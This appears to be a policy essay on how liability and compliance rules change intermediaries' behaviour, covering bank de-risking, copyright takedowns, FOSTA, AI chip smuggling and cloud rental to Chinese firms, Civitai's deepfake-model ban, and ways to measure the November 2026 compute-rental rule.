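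Meanwhile, banks dropped customers. In a 2018 GAO survey of banks near the border with Mexico, an estimated 80 percent had limited or refused accounts for types of customers that drew heavier regulatory scrutiny, such as cash-heavy businesses. Worldwide, the number of active correspondent banks, which handle foreign payments for other banks, fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, according to the Bank for International Settlements. Low profits explain some of that decline. The survey is better evidence that regulation led banks to drop customers, though the banks had a reason to blame their regulators.

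Banks' answers to the GAO fit the field experiment, in which banks turned away some risky customers but rarely investigated them more thoroughly. The hypothetical compute provider had the same reason to drop flagged customers.

### Removing whatever somebody complains about

When liability depends on knowledge, a complaint can give a host that knowledge. Leaving the material up then risks liability, while removing it, even if it is lawful, usually risks only annoying a customer.

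In 2004, Sjoera Nas of the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom tested how internet providers respond to copyright complaints. She placed a nineteenth-century text, long out of copyright, on sites at ten providers, then complained from a free email address in the name of an invented society that claimed to own the rights. Seven of the ten removed the text. Ten providers in one country are weak evidence of how common such removals are, but the text was so plainly lawful that a moment's reading would have shown the complaint was false.

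Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield (2016) studied American copyright notices on a much larger scale, examining about 1,800 requests chosen at random from more than 108 million, most of them sent to Google's search engine. In about 4 percent, the material didn't match the work that the sender claimed to own, and nearly 30 percent raised some question about validity. These aren't rates of wrongful removal, because the researchers assessed the notices and not what happened to the material afterwards. Some service providers admitted in interviews that they removed material when they were unsure about the claim. Few users make the objections that copyright law allows.

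In 2018, Congress exposed websites to a different kind of knowledge claim with FOSTA, a law against online sex trafficking. The law removed part of platforms' protection under Section 230 and covered those that knowingly assist, support or facilitate trafficking. It also made running a website with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution a federal crime. Craigslist closed its personal ads within days of the Senate vote, before the bill became law. Other sites banned discussions and advertisements they had tolerated.

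The Justice Department had charged the new crime in only one case by March 2021, the GAO reported. The GAO also found that the market had scattered to sites abroad, which made it harder for the police to gather evidence. In 2020, Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf published a study based on an online survey of 98 people who sold sex. About 72 percent said that their finances had become less stable, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The respondents were volunteers, recruited partly through activist networks. The survey also can't separate the effects of FOSTA from those of the FBI's seizure of Backpage, the largest advertising site, days before FOSTA became law.

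After FOSTA, Craigslist removed all its personal ads because it could not tell which were for trafficking. A model host similarly can't tell from a file which users will commit fraud, so it might remove whole types of model if liability for knowing facilitation covered such frauds. The copyright evidence fits model hosts less well, because almost anyone can read a short text to see whether it matches a complaint, while testing a model takes skill. A host could therefore either remove more without checking or ignore complaints it doesn't understand.

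### Chip smuggling before and after the 2025 guidance

Researchers have tried to estimate how many restricted chips reached China despite the controls, but nobody has emailed chip resellers under false names to see what they ask. The most detailed attempt at an estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, so a newer chip that is twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

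| Year | Chips smuggled | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range for H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1,289,000 |

The total, about 660,000 H100-equivalents, would be roughly a third of China's computing power. On these figures, smuggled computing power tripled in 2025, although the number of smuggled chips rose by only two-thirds, because smugglers had switched to more powerful chips.

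Epoch AI, a research group, reached its estimate in two ways. It added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also multiplied the number of sellers on China's gray market by the amount each was likely to sell. Both methods depend heavily on guesses. Before any discount for false allegations, 300,000 H100-equivalents would imply a total of 375,000 if investigators had detected 80 percent of the smuggling, and 3 million if they had detected 10 percent. Epoch AI based its central detection rate of about 25 percent partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total.

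CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had less data for its estimate of smuggling in 2024. Its researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but they warned that the data was patchy and probably unreliable. The CNAS and Epoch AI estimates aren't fully independent, because Epoch AI took much of its gray-market method from CNAS.

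This evidence cannot isolate the effect of BIS's May 2025 list of red flags for chip sales. A month before the list appeared, the United States had restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China, which gave Chinese buyers a new reason to smuggle. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips between April and July. Epoch AI has quarterly figures, but it produced them by dividing its annual estimates according to assumptions about supply and demand, so a mid-2025 change would reflect those assumptions, not the guidance's effect.

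Smuggling continued after the guidance. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It counted only chips named in public records, so 56 is a minimum and a poor guide to the trend. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling, but countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods being shipped through an intermediate port.

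Two cases suggest that verifying where chips are later on is more useful than a better questionnaire at the time of sale. Epoch AI counts a $120 million order of 2,400 chips as smuggled, although the order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff. Seeing the chips on one day doesn't prove where they will be a month later. In the second case, press reports say that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and that Nvidia had cataloged about 86,000 on site. If those figures are right, the count exposed a gap that a questionnaire would have missed, though some of the missing chips could have been in transit or storage.

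### From buying chips to renting them

Chinese companies could also lawfully rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes how the Shanghai startup INF Tech used about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, and how Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 in Japan. Tan considered such rentals legal as of May 2026.

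The amount of US compute that China rents through the cloud is even less certain than the amount smuggled. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, put it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure comes from rentals that journalists and companies had reported. The upper figure is all the capacity for rent anywhere, so Chinese customers can account for no more than a fraction of it. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower end, which would still be about as much compute as Epoch AI estimated had been smuggled in total.

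Controls on chip sales must have contributed to Chinese companies' shift to rentals, since a company that can't buy a chip has more reason to rent one. But the 2025 guidance can't have started the shift. In March 2025, two months before it appeared, four Chinese engineers flew to Kuala Lumpur with 80 terabytes of training data in their suitcases to use about 300 rented servers, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026).

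A check can change the paperwork without changing the customer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*, a Chinese AI company had signed its earlier rental agreement through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Singapore became stricter about AI exports, the Malaysian data center asked its client to register a Malaysian company instead, to avoid scrutiny. The data center knew who its customer was, so a duty to identify the customer would have been easy to satisfy. Only a rule that attached consequences to the customer's identity could have changed the outcome.

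### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai is a site where people share models for generating images. Many of its models were fine-tuned to reproduce a particular person's face and body. In 2025, Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of Oxford University identified nearly 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of this kind, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded the models almost 15 million times, and 96 percent of the models depicted women. Civitai already prohibited sexual images of real people, but it generally allowed the models that could produce them.

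In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models of real people. It also cited new laws, including the US Take It Down Act against nonconsensual intimate images. Civitai still lost its card payments that month. A card processor can stop processing payments without proving what a host knew or that a particular model broke the law.

The ban worked quickly on Civitai's own site. But in July, the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face, a much larger host. That is about a seventh of the number the Oxford researchers had counted, but users could also keep and trade copies privately, so nobody knows how many models remained in use. Nobody has measured whether people made fewer abusive images, either.

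The ban was also broader than the harm, since it covered a comedian who had agreed to a model of himself as well as a schoolgirl who hadn't. Craigslist's response to FOSTA was similarly broad but less justified, because many of its personal ads were from people looking for a date, while most of these models depicted people who had probably never consented. The case suggests that a company able to cut off a host's income can change the host's policy faster than a knowledge standard can. It is less informative about compute providers, whose customers can't copy the chips and take them elsewhere.

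### Too early for the November 2026 rule

Nobody can yet say whether the November rule on renting chips to Chinese-owned companies works, because existing data centers have until February to obtain licenses.

Early reports describe an immediate reaction. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Huxiu reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot had given up a $150 million rental in Indonesia and that lenders had frozen some loans to projects in Southeast Asia. Sources quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power.

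These reports measure canceled business. A canceled rental could mean that the rule stopped a customer it was meant to stop, or that a nervous lender abandoned a data center with no Chinese tenants. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, argues that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data center, which gives lenders reason to be nervous. A delayed deal may still go ahead in March with a license.

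Measuring the rule's effect would require knowing how much computing power Chinese-owned companies rented before it. BIS did not quantify this, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) noted. The applications that existing data centers file by February could provide part of the figure if BIS published totals, but they would omit operators that dropped their Chinese customers instead of applying. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses rented chips without some scheme for identifying customers, so records from such a scheme would help both to enforce the rule and to evaluate it.

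To test whether companies make the checks, researchers could copy Findley's method and ask resellers for 1,000 chips on behalf of real companies with different owners. They would record who asked for the ultimate parent, who asked for proof, and who refused an honest Malaysian startup. The main difficulty is that there may be too few companies renting out 1,000 chips at a time to detect an effect as small as the one Findley found. In that study, a customer profile suggesting terrorism reduced offers that didn't require ID by about three percentage points, and measuring the difference took 425 emails under that profile.

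Determining whether the checks catch anyone would require records of how many customers each provider examined, how many it found to have a Chinese parent company, and how many it refused without establishing whether they had one. A high refusal rate with few confirmed Chinese parents would resemble the banks' behavior near the Mexican border.

Evasion should be detectable too. The threshold equals about 758 H100s, so if the rule is pushing customers to split their orders, the number of rentals just below that size should jump after November. Researchers could compare that change with the change in rentals of about 500 chips, a size the rule gives nobody a reason to choose. They would also have to track computing power the rule doesn't cover. Tan warned that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to rent from data centers in the United States, where the November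 rule doesn't seem to apply. If rentals in Malaysia fell by 100,000 chips while Chinese-owned companies rented 100,000 more in Virginia, or smugglers brought that many more into China, the rule would have moved the computing power without reducing the total.
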